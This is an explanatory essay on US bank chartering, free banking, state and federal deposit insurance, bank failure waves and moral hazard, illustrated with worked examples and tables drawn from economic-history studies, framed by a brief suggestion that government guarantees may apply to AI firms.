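# Bank charters, deposit insurance and waves of bank failure in the United States, and what they suggest about government backing of AI firms

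## How banks open, how they fail, and why a guarantee changes their choices

A bank in the United States needs a charter, which is permission to operate from either a state or the federal government. Since 1934 most banks have also had deposit insurance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency, promises to repay depositors if their bank fails, up to a limit that is now $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Congress and the state legislatures have changed the rules on charters and insurance many times.

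The United States has had unusually many banks. At the end of 1998 it had 8,774, while Canada had 8 domestic banks and 43 foreign ones, according to *Has Deregulation Affected Births, Deaths, and Marriages in the U.S. Commercial Banking* (Jeon and Miller, 2005). American banks have also failed in waves. Panics struck in 1873, 1884, 1893 and 1907, thousands of banks closed in the 1920s and early 1930s, and the 1980s and early 1990s brought the highest failure rates since the Great Depression. This record helps show how firms start, take risks and fail when a government controls entry and promises to cover losses. Such a promise also matters for firms outside banking whose creditors expect a government to step in, and AI companies may turn out to be among them.

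### The balance sheet, insolvency and runs

A bank's balance sheet shows what the bank owns and how it paid for it. Its assets are mostly loans and bonds, with some cash. It funds them with deposits, which it must repay, other borrowing, and capital, which is the owners' own money. For every $100 of assets that insured institutions held at the end of 2025, about $53 was loans, and domestic deposits funded about $73, based on totals in the FDIC's *Statistics at a Glance*.

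Losses fall on capital first. A bank might have assets of 100, deposits of 96 and capital of 4. If it writes off loans worth 3, its capital shrinks to 1 and its depositors lose nothing. If it writes off 6, it owns 94 and owes 96. It is then insolvent, meaning it could not repay everyone even if it had time to sell all its assets at full value. Banks have little room for error because their profits are small relative to their assets. FDIC (2026) put the industry's return on assets at an annual rate of 1.37 percent for the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a loss of 6 on assets of 100 equals more than four years of earnings.

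A run can close a bank even if its loans are sound. Depositors can ask for their money on any day, while borrowers repay over years, so a bank facing many withdrawals at once must sell assets quickly at a poor price. Suppose a bank holds 10 in cash and 90 in good loans, owes depositors 96, and can get only 80 percent of what the loans are worth in a quick sale. To pay out 26, it uses up its cash and sells loans worth 20 for 16. The loss of 4 wipes out its capital, and any further withdrawal leaves it insolvent. If everyone withdraws, the bank can raise only 82, so it pays early arrivals in full and has nothing left for the last. A depositor who trusts the loans but fears that others will withdraw therefore has good reason to run too. In 1983, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave this account its standard mathematical form, in which it is sensible for each depositor to do what the others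 do.

It is often hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart, because the value of a bank's assets can depend on whether it has to sell them. Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* reported the FDIC's figures on those losses for the third quarter of 2026, when the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.44 to 5.29 percent. Older bonds that pay less than new ones lose value when yields rise. A bank that can hold them until they mature gets its money back, but one that must sell them to pay departing depositors takes the loss at once. Whether that bank counts as insolvent then depends on how many depositors leave.

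### What a charter permits

A charter allows a firm to take deposits from the public and lend the money out, subject to conditions. The conditions cover how much capital the owners must put in, what kinds of assets the bank may hold, and where it may have offices. Some states long allowed only unit banking, which limits a bank to a single office. The earliest banks got their charters from individual states. The National Banking Act of 1864 added a federal charter, which the Comptroller of the Currency grants. Banks can still choose between a state and a federal charter, an arrangement bankers call the dual banking system.

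Today's founders normally need the FDIC's consent as well. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that the FDIC announced in August 2026. The agency aims to give a contingent authorisation within 120 days of receiving a complete application and a final approval within the following 12 months. Before the bank opens, the agency then checks that it has met every condition.

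Most businesses don't need this kind of permission, and economists generally count free entry and exit as a strength. Jeon and Miller give the usual reason for treating banks differently: one bank's collapse can destroy confidence in the others. They infer that regulation probably kept both openings and closings in the twentieth century lower than they would have been without it. That is plausible, though there was no unregulated American banking industry in those decades to compare with.

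### Counting openings and closings

The founding rate is the number of banks that open in a given period, and the mortality rate is the share of existing banks that close in it. Sociologists in organizational ecology use these rates to study populations of firms, somewhat as biologists study populations of animals. Singh and Lumsden (1990) point out in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* that a firm does not exist before its founding, so researchers cannot track individual firms beforehand and have to count foundings for the whole population or its environment. The date of a founding is also hard to determine. Most researchers ignore attempts to start a firm and count it as founded once it operates or incorporates.

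New banks are easier to track than new firms in most industries because each has a charter and an opening date on file. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, reported that more founders were applying to start new ("de novo") banks. The paper also reported that the decline in new banks began well before the 2008 crisis, and that research suggests openings are unlikely to return to earlier levels even under much looser rules.

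Closings need more careful counting because a bank can disappear without failing. In a merger, another bank buys it and takes over its customers, and the bank being sold may have been healthy. When a bank fails, its regulators take charge and often transfer its deposits to a healthy bank, so to a customer the failure looks much like a merger. When United Fidelity Bank failed in 2026, for example, First Citizens agreed to take its deposits and assets. Jeon and Miller count only mergers completed without government help as mergers, and they group assisted mergers with failures. A study that counted assisted mergers as ordinary mergers would show considerably fewer failures in the 1980s.

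Few of the banks that disappeared recently had failed. ABA Banking Journal (2026), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, and its *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026) summarise the FDIC's counts for October 2025 to June 2026. The period began with 4,379 insured institutions. Over the nine months 8 banks opened, 126 merged into others, 14 sold themselves to institutions the FDIC does not insure, 2 closed voluntarily and 2 failed. In total, about 3.3 percent of banks disappeared, including the roughly 0.05 percent that failed.

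Founding and mortality also affect each other. Singh and Lumsden describe the argument that some failures encourage foundings by freeing staff, customers and money for new firms, while a large number of failures discourages founders. In most populations young organisations die at higher rates than old ones, which ecologists call the liability of newness. But a 1999 study by Robert DeYoung, which Jeon and Miller summarise, found that new banks failed less often than established ones in their first few years, then more often, and finally at about the same rate. He attributed the delay to the owners' starting capital, which covers a new bank's early losses. Weaker banks use it up before they earn a steady profit. The failures that follow a burst of bank openings will therefore tend to come some years later, when the rules that allowed the burst may already have changed.

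### How many banks there have been

No single series covers the whole period, and the available ones do not all include the same institutions. For the years up to 1940, the table below relies mainly on Macmillan's *American Banks and Bank Failures, 1920–1940*, a textbook table drawn from official historical statistics. The 1914 figure comes from FRED's *All Banks in the United States*, a Federal Reserve series whose 1920 count is 29,715, about 1,200 below Macmillan's. Either way, the number of banks peaked at close to 30,000 in 1920 or 1921.

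| Year | Number of banks | Failures in the year | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 26,150 | not given | all banks |
| 1920 | 30,909 | 168 | all banks |
| 1929 | 25,568 | 659 | all banks |
| 1931 | 22,242 | 2,294 | all banks |
| 1933 | 14,771 | 4,004 | all banks |
| 1934 | 15,913 | 61 | all banks |
| 1940 | 15,076 | 48 | all banks |
| 1984 | 14,496 | not given | commercial banks only |
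| 2025 | 3,815 | not given | commercial banks only |
| September 2026 | 4,205 | not given | all insured banks and savings institutions |

The number of commercial banks began falling well before the Depression. FRED's *End-of-Year Number of All Incorporated Commercial Banks* drops from 29,018 in 1921 to 23,695 in 1929, a loss of 18 percent over years that were prosperous for most of the country. Failures equalled about a tenth of all banks in 1931 and more than a quarter in 1933, though the 1933 share is somewhat inflated if that year's count came after most of the closures. In 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance, 61 banks failed. Insurance does not explain the whole drop, because the weakest banks had already gone by then.

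For the next fifty years the total hardly changed. The number of commercial banks then fell by about 74 percent between 1984 and the end of 2025, but this decline had little in common with that of the 1930s. Banking Exchange's *US banks continue to decline in number* quotes the economist William Emmons, who noted that fewer than 600 banks, and less than 5 percent of the total, disappeared in any year between 1984 and 2020. He saw mergers continuing at a high rate while new charters had dwindled to almost none. Failures have risen a little recently. EconoTimes' *Seven U.S. Banks Had Failed by Nov. 27, Highest Since 2017* (2026) counted seven in 2026 by November 27, compared with two in each of the previous two years.

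### What deposit insurance fixes and what it removes

If depositors at the sound bank that could raise only 82 in a hurry know that an insurer will cover the full 96 they are owed, none of them gains by withdrawing first. They leave their money in, the bank keeps its loans until the borrowers repay, and the insurer pays nothing. A guarantee that depositors believe may therefore prevent a pure run without ever costing the insurer anything. The FDIC's fund held $161.1 billion in mid-2026, only 1.48 percent of the deposits it insured, so the guarantee is credible because the federal government backs the fund. Deposits above the insurance limit are not covered, and their owners can still run.

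The promise does cost money when a bank is insolvent, and it changes behaviour before any loss occurs. Depositors who could lose money have a reason to watch their bank. If it takes risks, they can ask for more interest or move their money elsewhere. Economists call this pressure market discipline. Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn argued in 1991 that the right to withdraw at any moment, which makes runs possible, also lets depositors keep a banker in check. The check is crude, since few savers can judge a bank's loans and frightened ones may leave good banks along with bad. But a fully insured depositor has no reason to apply this pressure, and neither does a creditor who expects a rescue that no law promises (an implicit guarantee). The owners can then take more risk without paying more for their funding. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part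 of the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank with assets of 100, deposits of 96 and capital of 4 can choose between two loan books. The safe one returns 104 for certain. The risky one returns either 120 or 80 with equal probability. Its average return is 100, so it is the worse investment. Deposits pay no interest, and limited liability means the owners can lose no more than their stake.

| | Safe book | Risky book |
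|---|---|---|
| Expected return on the whole book | 104 | 100 |
| Insured: owners expect | 8 | 12 |
| Insured: insurer expects to lose | 0 | 8 |
| Uninsured: depositors ask for | 96 | 112 |
| Uninsured: owners expect | 8 | 4 |

With insured deposits, the safe book leaves the owners 104 − 96 = 8. The risky book leaves them 120 − 96 = 24 if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly, an average of 12. In the bad case the assets fall 16 short of the deposits and the insurer pays the difference, so its expected loss is 8. The owners choose the risky book because they expect 4 more from it, even though its loans earn 4 less on average. The insurer's expected loss of 8 is the sum of these two amounts.

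Without insurance, depositors who expect the bank to choose the risky book know that half the time they will get back only 80 between them. To receive 96 on average, they need 112 in the good case, because half of 112 plus half of 80 is 96. The owners then keep 120 − 112 = 8 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 4 on average. With the safe book, depositors ask for only 96 and the owners keep 8, so the owners choose the safe book.

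This depends on depositors seeing which book the bank picks, and on the bank sticking to it. If the owners could promise safety, collect deposits at 96 and then switch to the risky book, they would expect to earn 12 again. Wary depositors would therefore ask for 112 from the start. The safe book returns less than that, which would leave the owners nothing, so they would pick the risky book and expect to earn 4. Market discipline works only to the extent that depositors can monitor the bank and threaten to withdraw.

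Insured owners also gain more from a larger gamble. If the risky book returns 100 plus or minus a spread *s* greater than 4, the owners expect (4 + *s*)/2 and the insurer expects to lose (*s* − 4)/2. Each unit added to the spread leaves the average return unchanged but moves half a unit from the insurer to the owners, who prefer the gamble to the safe 8 once *s* exceeds 12. Robert Merton showed in 1977 that such a guarantee can be priced as a put option, a contract that pays its holder when an asset falls below a set value. Options are worth more when the asset's value swings more widely.

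Owners are less inclined to gamble when more of their own capital is at stake. If they supply *K* of the funding for the original two books, with total assets still at 100, they expect 4 + *K* from the safe book and 10 + *K*/2 from the risky one, so they prefer the safe book once *K* is above 12. With no capital, they expect 4 from the safe book and 10 from the risky one. If the bank already owes 104 against assets of 100, they expect nothing from the safe book and 8 from the risky one. Many savings and loan associations were in roughly this position in the 1980s.

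The example assumes that everyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average outcomes. An owner with all her wealth in the bank might prefer a certain 8 to an even chance of 24 or nothing. The example also assumes that the insurer's premium does not vary with risk. A flat premium that the owners pay in advance lowers both of their figures equally, so it doesn't change their choice. A premium of 8 charged only on the risky book would cut their 12 to 4, as uninsured depositors would have done, but the insurer would have to know the loan book as well as those depositors did. Finally, the example assumes that nobody supervises the bank. An examiner who could forbid the risky book or require capital above 12 would remove the temptation. A charter so valuable that the owners feared losing it might do the same.

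## Charters and bank founding from the 1790s to 1921

### Charters voted one at a time

In the first decades of the republic, the founders of a bank usually needed a special act of their state legislature. Rolnick and Weber (1983) explain in *New Evidence on the Free Banking Era* that founders had to convince legislators that the area needed another bank and that they themselves knew how to run one. Early banks lent largely by issuing their own notes, which were promises to pay gold or silver coin (specie) on demand. The notes circulated as money, so a bank could fund its loans cheaply as long as people kept its notes instead of asking for coin.

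States had a financial interest in who received bank charters. According to a Cato Institute article on branching, Sylla, Legler and Wallis found that Massachusetts and Delaware drew most of their revenue from bank regulation in the early nineteenth century. A charter was presumably worth more to its holders, and easier to tax, when the state granted few of them.

Legislatures still sometimes granted many charters. Albert Gallatin, a former Treasury secretary, counted 88 state banks in 1811, 246 in 1816 and about 330 in 1830, and federal figures show 788 by the start of 1837. Growth was fastest around the times when the federal bank lost its charter. Rolnick and Weber note that the First Bank of the United States (1791–1811) and the Second (1816–36) reportedly restrained state banks that issued too many notes. When each federal bank had closed or was about to, legislatures chartered more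 state banks. The number of state banks therefore more than doubled in the seven years before any state passed a free banking law.

### Free banking

Free banking laws replaced the special act with a list of conditions. Anyone with the minimum capital could open a bank wherever they liked. Michigan passed the first such law in 1837, New York and Georgia followed in 1838, and 18 states had one by 1860. The laws closely controlled how a bank could issue notes, so "free" referred only to entry. A free bank had to deposit state or federal bonds with a state official as security for its notes. It kept the interest on the bonds as long as it paid specie to everyone who presented a note. If it refused even one noteholder, the state closed the bank and sold the bonds to repay the noteholders. Most of the laws also gave noteholders first claim on the bank's other assets.

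The number of free banks in New York rose from 50 in November 1843 to 93 in March 1848, 232 in September 1854 and 289 in December 1862, by Rolnick and Weber's count from state auditors' reports. Some of these were older banks that reorganised under the free banking law when their charters ran out, especially after the state constitution of 1846 ended special bank charters. Wisconsin had 8 free banks in July 1853 and 108 in January 1861. Indiana's boom was brief, with 46 free banks in July 1854 and 16 by the start of 1859. Minnesota went from 2 to 13 in the first half of 1859 and had 5 a year later.

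In seven of the 18 states, including Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, very little free banking took place. A law that permits entry has little effect if founders can already get charters easily or see no profit in a new bank. States also differed in other ways that affected founders, including whether banks could open branches and whether the state set up its own bank (Weber 2006, *New Evidence on State Banking Before the Civil War*). Comparisons between states with and without free banking therefore reflect these differences as well as the entry rule.

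### Were free banks frauds?

Many textbooks describe the free banks as "wildcat" banks, run by swindlers who opened an office in country so remote that only wildcats lived there, spent their notes in distant towns and vanished before anyone could exchange the notes for coin. The best-known evidence comes from Michigan. Dwyer (1996) quotes a bank commissioner's account of boxes that supposedly held a bank's silver. Under a thin layer of coin, inspectors found lead and nails, and in one box broken window glass.

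The deposited bonds should have made this kind of fraud unprofitable, but a badly written law could make it profitable. Suppose that a bond with a face value of $100 sells for $80, and the state accepts it as security for $100 of notes. Founders can buy bonds for $80,000, receive $100,000 of notes, spend them and abandon the bank with a $20,000 profit. When the state sells the bonds, the noteholders get 80 cents on the dollar. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff argued that trouble arose where states valued bonds at face value, and where officials failed to enforce the law. In *The Free Banking Era* (Rockoff, 1974), he noted that swindles were also possible under special charters, but less likely because the swindlers first needed the legislature's cooperation.

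Rolnick and Weber tested the story against records of every free bank they could trace in four states. They chose New York for its good reputation, Minnesota for its bad one, and Wisconsin and Indiana as mixed cases. They counted a bank as failed only if it closed and paid its noteholders less than face value, because the laws were meant to protect notes, not deposits or shares.

| State and years | Free banks | Closed by 1863 | Failed | Failed, % of banks with known outcome | Average years in business | Estimated loss to noteholders |
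|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1838–63 | 449 | 160 | 34 | 8 | 7.9 | $597,000 |
| Wisconsin, 1852–63 | 140 | 79 | 37 | 26 | 4.3 | $503,000 |
| Indiana, 1852–63 | 104 | 89 | 24 | 31 | 2.0 | $374,000 |
| Minnesota, 1858–62 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 56 | not given | $165,000 |
| All four | 709 | 339 | 104 | 15 | 6.3 (without Minnesota) | $1.6 million |

Almost half of the banks Rolnick and Weber studied closed, but fewer than a third of those closings were failures, in which noteholders lost money. Writers on the period have often treated all closings as failures. Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013), for example, write in *The Failure of Private Regulation* that about half of all banks failed in the free banking era. That matches Rolnick and Weber's rate of closings but is about three times their rate of failures.

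The loss of $1.6 million is an estimate, because some banks left no record of their final circulation or of what they paid. The total ranges from $1.4 million to $2.1 million, depending on how those banks are treated. For comparison, New York's free banks alone had $35 million of notes in circulation at the end of 1862. Judged by what its bank eventually paid, a New York note picked at random was never worth less than 99 cents on the dollar. The equivalent figure for Wisconsin fell to 88 cents in January 1861, and Minnesota's was 50 cents or less until July 1859.

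Most free banks were probably not wildcats, because wildcats would have closed within months and only 14 percent of the banks in New York, Wisconsin and Indiana lasted less than a year. The share was much higher in Indiana, where 48 of the 104 banks closed within a year, including 30 that never appeared in any official report of condition. Yet holders of failed Indiana banks' notes lost only about 11 to 15 cents on the dollar, less than in the other states, so these short-lived banks look more like bad ventures than thefts. The evidence of fraud is stronger in Minnesota. Noteholders of failed banks there lost 71 cents on the dollar, and the state auditor reported in 1861 that some banks had no office in the state and that their notes circulated only in Wisconsin.

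The estimates leave out losses to depositors and shareholders, and the cost of waiting for the state to pay. They also leave out Michigan, whose records burned. Rolnick and Weber found a commissioners' report of January 1839 on more than 20 Michigan free banks then in liquidation. The commissioners were confident that all but two could repay their noteholders in full, but Dwyer describes heavy losses to noteholders in Michigan. The commissioners were predicting, in the middle of a depression, what the banks' assets would sell for, so their confidence is weak evidence of what noteholders received.

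### Falling bond prices

A free bank could fail without fraud. Suppose an honest banker deposits bonds worth $100,000 and issues $100,000 of notes. If the bonds fall to $85,000, they no longer cover the notes. Noteholders then have the same reason to run as worried depositors, and selling the bonds would not raise enough to redeem all the notes.

In *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures* (1982), Rolnick and Weber found that most failures happened when bond prices were dropping. In a revised version, *The Causes of Free Bank Failures*, they concluded that falling bond prices account for far more failures than wildcat banking does. In Wisconsin, for example, all the failures came in 1860 and 1861, as the approach of the Civil War pushed down the price of Southern state bonds, which many western banks had deposited. The number of free banks in the state dropped from 108 to 62 in the year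 to January 1862.

The same fall in bond prices did the most harm to banks that had left themselves more exposed to it. In *Free Bank Failures In New York and Wisconsin*, Economopoulos found that the surviving banks generally had more loans and specie before prices fell, and had issued more deposits and fewer notes, than the banks that closed. Dwyer and Hafer reached a similar result in *Bank failures in banking panics*. They found that the riskiness of a bank's bond holdings before a panic helped predict whether it failed and how much its noteholders lost.

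Economopoulos (1988) pointed out in *Illinois Free Banking Experience* that Rolnick and Weber had examined only four of the ten states where free banking was active. They left out Illinois, which had more free banks than any state except New York. In a later study, *Illinois Free Banks*, Economopoulos sorted the state's banks by owner. Those owned by Chicago private bankers generally closed without loss to noteholders. At the others, noteholders' losses depended on which bonds the bank had held.

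Jaremski (2010), in *Free Bank Failures*, used annual balance sheets for almost every American bank of the period to estimate each bank's chance of failing in a given year. He counted nearly 30 percent of 872 free banks as failures, while Rolnick and Weber, using much the same definition, found 15 percent. The additional states in Jaremski's data cannot explain the whole gap, because his sample has only 163 more banks and nearly all of them would have had to fail to raise the rate to 30 percent. The two datasets must also differ in which banks they include or how they classify some closings, so the true failure rate is less certain than either figure suggests.

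Jaremski concluded that the underlying problem was the rule requiring banks to back their notes with bonds. Banks that held more loans and issued fewer notes, and so owned fewer bonds, were less likely to fail. The rule was meant to make notes safe, but it pushed banks to put much of their money into one kind of asset, so many were hurt at once when that asset lost value. Easy entry explains the large number of banks but not the timing of their failures.

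### The National Bank Acts and the tax on state notes

During the Civil War, Congress created a national banking system modeled on free banking. Under the act of 1863, which Congress rewrote in 1864, founders who met set conditions could get a charter from the new Comptroller of the Currency. National banks had to secure their notes with United States bonds instead of state bonds, which had been the weakest part of free banking and had caused many free banks to fail. The requirement also gave the government a market for its debt during the war.

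The main barrier to entry was the capital requirement. A national bank needed at least $50,000 in a town of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in a larger one, and $200,000 in a city of more than 50,000. These were fixed dollar amounts, whereas modern rules set capital as a share of a bank's assets, so a village that could support only a small bank still had to raise the full $50,000. Until 1875 Congress also capped the total value of national bank notes, which limited how many new banks could profitably open.

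At first few state banks gave up their charters for national ones. In 1865 Congress placed a 10 percent tax on state bank notes that banks paid out, starting the following year. The tax was higher than the return on most loans, so issuing state notes became unprofitable. Standard historical figures show 1,466 state banks and 66 national banks in 1863, and 247 state banks and 1,640 national banks in 1868. Most of the new national banks were state banks that had switched charters. The total rose only from 1,532 to 1,887, so the acts and the tax changed who supervised banks far more than how many banks there were.

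The tax was designed to end state chartering, but it applied only to banknotes, and banks could also fund themselves with deposits. As customers paid by cheque more often, banks had less need for notes and could lend without issuing any. State banks multiplied again from the 1870s and outnumbered national banks by the mid-1890s.

### Cheaper charters and 30,000 banks

Congress responded to the revival of state banking by lowering the capital required for a national charter. The Gold Standard Act of March 1900 let founders open a national bank with $25,000 in a place of up to 3,000 people, half the previous minimum. The number of national banks rose from 3,484 in 1890 to 3,731 in 1900, and then to 7,138 in 1910.

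The timing suggests that the capital rule had been holding founders back, but the act doesn't explain the whole rise. Farm prices had recovered after 1896, and country towns wanted credit. The number of state-chartered banks, which the act did not affect, grew even faster, from roughly 5,000 to 14,000 in the same decade, according to a commonly cited series. Many states were also competing to charter banks. Some let a small-town bank open with $10,000 or less in capital, and state banks could generally hold smaller reserves. Yue and colleagues report that national banks in New York City had to keep cash equal to 25 percent of their deposits, compared with 15 percent for state banks.

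Founders could therefore choose the more lenient regulator. A legislature or Comptroller that demanded more capital than its rival risked losing banks, fees and influence. Unit banking reinforced the effect, since a growing town usually got a new bank instead of a branch of an existing one. Around 1920, the number of banks was near its peak of 30,000, with one bank for roughly every 3,400 people. Only about a quarter had national charters. Many banks had little capital and lent almost entirely to farmers within a few miles. Regulators did not deliberately restrict the founding of new banks until the banking laws of the 1930s.

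### Do existing banks attract new ones?

Laws are only one influence on founders. Organizational ecologists argue that the founding rate also depends on density, the number of firms of the same kind that already exist. Freeman and Audia explain why in *Community Context and Founding Processes of Banking Organizations*. When a kind of organization is rare, each new one makes it more familiar, and customers and investors become more willing to trust the next. Once there are many, they compete for the same customers and money, and founding becomes less attractive. The founding rate should therefore rise at first as the number of firms grows, then fall.

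A common way to write this is

founding rate = *r* × exp(*aN* − *bN*²),

where *N* is the number of existing firms, *r* is a base rate set by other conditions, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers estimated from the data. For small *N* the first term dominates and the rate rises. The squared term overtakes it later, and the rate peaks at *N* = *a*/(2*b*). If *a* were 0.04 and *b* 0.0002, foundings would be most frequent with 100 banks in existence, at about seven times the base rate. A change in the law can enter the equation as a term that raises or lowers the rate at every *N*. Researchers can then ask whether a rule changed foundings more than the number of banks would have done.

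In 1991, James Ranger-Moore, Jane Banaszak-Holl and Michael Hannan applied this kind of model to Manhattan banks from 1791 to 1980. They compared the banks with American life insurance companies to see whether the theory holds in regulated industries where founders need the government's permission. Manhattan suits the question because it went through legislative chartering, free banking, national charters and federal insurance.

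The effects of density and law on bank founding are hard to separate. Manhattan had few banks in the 1810s and 1820s partly because the legislature granted few charters, so a low founding rate at low density could reflect scarce permission as much as public unfamiliarity with banks. The same problem arises with New York State's free banks. Rolnick and Weber's counts imply that their number rose by about 10 a year from 1843 to 1848, about 21 a year from 1848 to 1854, and about 7 a year from 1854 to 1862. The theory predicts this rise and fall, but the new constitution of 1846 led founders to use the free banking law just before the fastest growth, and a panic interrupted growth in the later years. These increases are also net of closings, so they understate how many banks opened.

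Years with many foundings also tend to follow one another, so ordinary estimates can make an effect look more certain than it is. Barron and Hannan (1991), in *Autocorrelation and Density Dependence in Organizational Founding Rates*, reanalysed six populations of organisations with a method that allows for this pattern.

### A private club for New York banks

While Congress was lowering the capital needed to open a bank, the largest banks in New York were raising the capital needed to join their association, the New York Clearing House. It began in 1853, when 52 banks agreed to settle their cheques with one another in one place. In the Panic of 1857 it also began making emergency loans. A member short of cash could borrow loan certificates and use them to settle with other members, which left its cash free for depositors. If the borrower failed, the members shared the loss in proportion to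 their capital. Each member therefore had a reason to care how the others behaved, and the association disciplined them in normal times.

The share of Manhattan's banks that belonged to the clearing house fell from about 90 percent in 1853 to less than 40 percent by 1907, while the minimum capital for admission rose tenfold. The clearing house also kept out trust companies, which took deposits and made loans under different charters with lighter rules. In 1903 it required trust companies that cleared cheques through a member to keep a cash reserve of 15 percent. Most gave up their clearing arrangements instead.

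In October 1907, a failed attempt to corner the shares of a copper company set off runs on the banks and trust companies that had financed it. The New York Clearing House helped three affected members, but on October 22 it refused a loan to the Knickerbocker Trust Company, the third-largest trust company in the city, because it lent emergency money only to members. Knickerbocker failed, and ten banks and trust companies in the New York area failed within four days. The runs spread from trust companies to national banks, including some that the Clearing House was supposed to protect.

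Yue and colleagues measured the effect of this exclusion with data on all 240 banks and trust companies headquartered in Manhattan between 1853 and 1913. Of these, 129 failed, including 63 that were absorbed by other institutions. Voluntary mergers did not count as failures. The researchers estimated each institution's chance of failing in a given year from market conditions and its size, age, capital, loans, charter type and club membership. Because the club chose strong banks, they made members and non-members easier to compare by giving more weight to institutions whose membership was unlikely given their size and finances.

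Members were much less likely to fail, but their advantage shrank as more institutions stayed outside. A rise of 14 percentage points in the share outside (one standard deviation) multiplied a member's odds of failing by 2.5. The estimated equation implies that a member's odds of failing were about 5 percent of a similar non-member's when 10 percent of institutions were outside, and about 28 percent when 38 percent were outside, the average over the period. The advantage vanished when about 58 percent were outside, and by 1907 the share was more than 60 percent. There was weaker evidence that exclusion did the most damage when many outsiders were already failing.

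The weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers could observe, and the club may have judged applicants partly on things that never appeared on a balance sheet. The share of outsiders also grew alongside trust companies, speculation and the city. The study therefore cannot show how much safer Manhattan would have been if the club had admitted everyone. The refusal of Knickerbocker shows that when help is promised only to some institutions, they can still be exposed to runs that start elsewhere. Congress created the Federal Reserve as a central bank in 1913, and it took over as emergency lender the next year. By then, several states had responded to the panic by insuring bank deposits.

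## State deposit insurance, 1907 to 1930

Between 1907 and 1917, eight states passed laws to insure bank deposits. All eight schemes had closed by the end of 1930, and depositors in seven of the states lost money. Because only state-chartered banks joined, an insured bank and an uninsured national bank often did business in the same town and lent to the same farmers. Economists have used that overlap to test whether insurance leads banks to take more risk, as it led the owners in the earlier example to choose the risky loan book.

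### Schemes before the Civil War

The FDIC's *Antecedents of Federal Deposit Insurance* traces the idea of state deposit insurance to New York in 1829 and to Joshua Forman, a Syracuse businessman. Forman borrowed it from Canton, where merchants licensed to trade with foreigners were liable for one another's debts. Vermont, Indiana, Michigan, Ohio and Iowa had adopted similar systems by 1858. The systems mainly protected banknotes, though several also covered deposits.

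The state schemes had very different results. In Indiana, member banks guaranteed one another's debts instead of paying into a fund, and a board on which every member had a seat could close any of them without appeal. No member failed in 30 years. Michigan collected small yearly payments into a fund, but banks began failing before the fund had much in it, and the scheme ended $1.2 million short. The free banking laws then let founders open banks outside the schemes, and the federal tax of 1865 on state banknotes ended the schemes that remained.

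### How the eight state funds worked

The states that tried deposit insurance again after the Panic of 1907 copied the earlier insurance funds rather than Indiana's mutual guarantee. Warburton's (1959) history for the FDIC, *Deposit Insurance in Eight States During the Period 1908-1930*, describes the rules and membership of each scheme.

| State | Years in operation | Which state-chartered banks joined | Regular yearly charge, % of insured deposits | Most banks insured at once |
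|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 1908–23 | all | 0.20 | 695 |
| Kansas | 1909–29 | those that chose to | 0.05 | 714 |
| Texas | 1910–27 | all that did not post security instead | 0.25 | 990 |
| Nebraska | 1911–30 | all | 0.10 | 1,009 |
| Mississippi | 1914–30 | all, after a voluntary first year | 0.05 | 306 |
| South Dakota | 1916–27 | all | 0.25 | 566 |
| North Dakota | 1917–29 | all | 0.05 | 723 |
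| Washington | 1917–21 | those that chose to | 0.10 | 116 |

Member banks paid a yearly assessment until the fund reached a target size. If failures drained the fund, officials could levy special assessments, which most of the laws capped. No state promised its own money if the fund ran out, although one later issued bonds to pay its fund's remaining debts.

The charges were low and did not vary with a bank's riskiness. A North Dakota bank with $200,000 of insured deposits paid $100 a year. The state wanted a fund equal to 2 percent of insured deposits. Leaving aside any initial payments, the regular charge would have taken 40 years to raise that much, even if no bank failed.

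Only Kansas, in its first two years, limited how much of a depositor's money it insured. Most states did limit the interest a bank could pay on an insured deposit, to stop members from using the guarantee to outbid neighbouring banks. Mississippi's ceiling was 4 percent, and Texas insured only deposits that paid no interest. Most states also required a special examination before a bank joined, but Warburton judged that these were mostly perfunctory. Examiners had little time, and supervisors who had let a weak bank stay open were reluctant to close it when it applied.

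### Supporters, opponents and the national banks

Small rural banks lobbied for insurance because most of their borrowers grew the same one or two crops, so a bad harvest or a rumour could close a bank. Large city banks fought the laws because they expected to pay for the small banks' losses on farm loans. The economist Eugene White found in 1981 that the states that adopted insurance had unit banking and low capital requirements (cited in Calomiris and Jaremski, *Stealing Deposits*, 2016). Colorado, Minnesota and Missouri had similar banks and narrowly rejected insurance. Mississippi and Washington seem to have adopted it hastily after local bank failures.

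Competition between states helped to spread the laws. Kansas banks near the border pressed for insurance because they feared losing deposits to insured banks in Oklahoma. According to the Society of Paper Money Collectors, William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1908, argued that this kind of pressure would eventually lead to a national guarantee.

Five of the eight laws allowed national banks to join. Warburton reports that the US Attorney General ruled against this in July 1908 and that the Comptroller of the Currency forbade it. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the ban to the Supreme Court, but the Court's best-known decision on these laws, which upheld Oklahoma's power to make state banks pay for deposit insurance, came in 1911. A national bank's depositors therefore stayed uninsured even where every state bank in town was insured.

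### Comparing insured and uninsured banks

A simple comparison of states with and without insurance could mislead. Legislators may adopt insurance because their banks are already in trouble, and the trouble would then look like a result of the insurance. To address this, Calomiris and Jaremski used a triple difference, comparing each insured bank with itself before insurance began, with national banks in the same state, and with state and national banks in states without insurance.

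In simplified form, their equation is

outcome = *a* × (insurance is active in the bank's state) + *b* × (the bank is insured) + *c* × (a state-chartered bank, with insurance active in its own or a neighbouring state) + controls.

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the bank in that year and 0 otherwise. The number *a* captures anything that happened to all banks in an insurance state, such as a good harvest, and *c* captures anything that favoured state-chartered banks across the region, such as their greater freedom to lend on farmland. With those accounted for, *b* is the estimated effect of insurance on the banks that had it. The controls include a separate base level for every bank and every year, along with the county's population, crops and number of banks.

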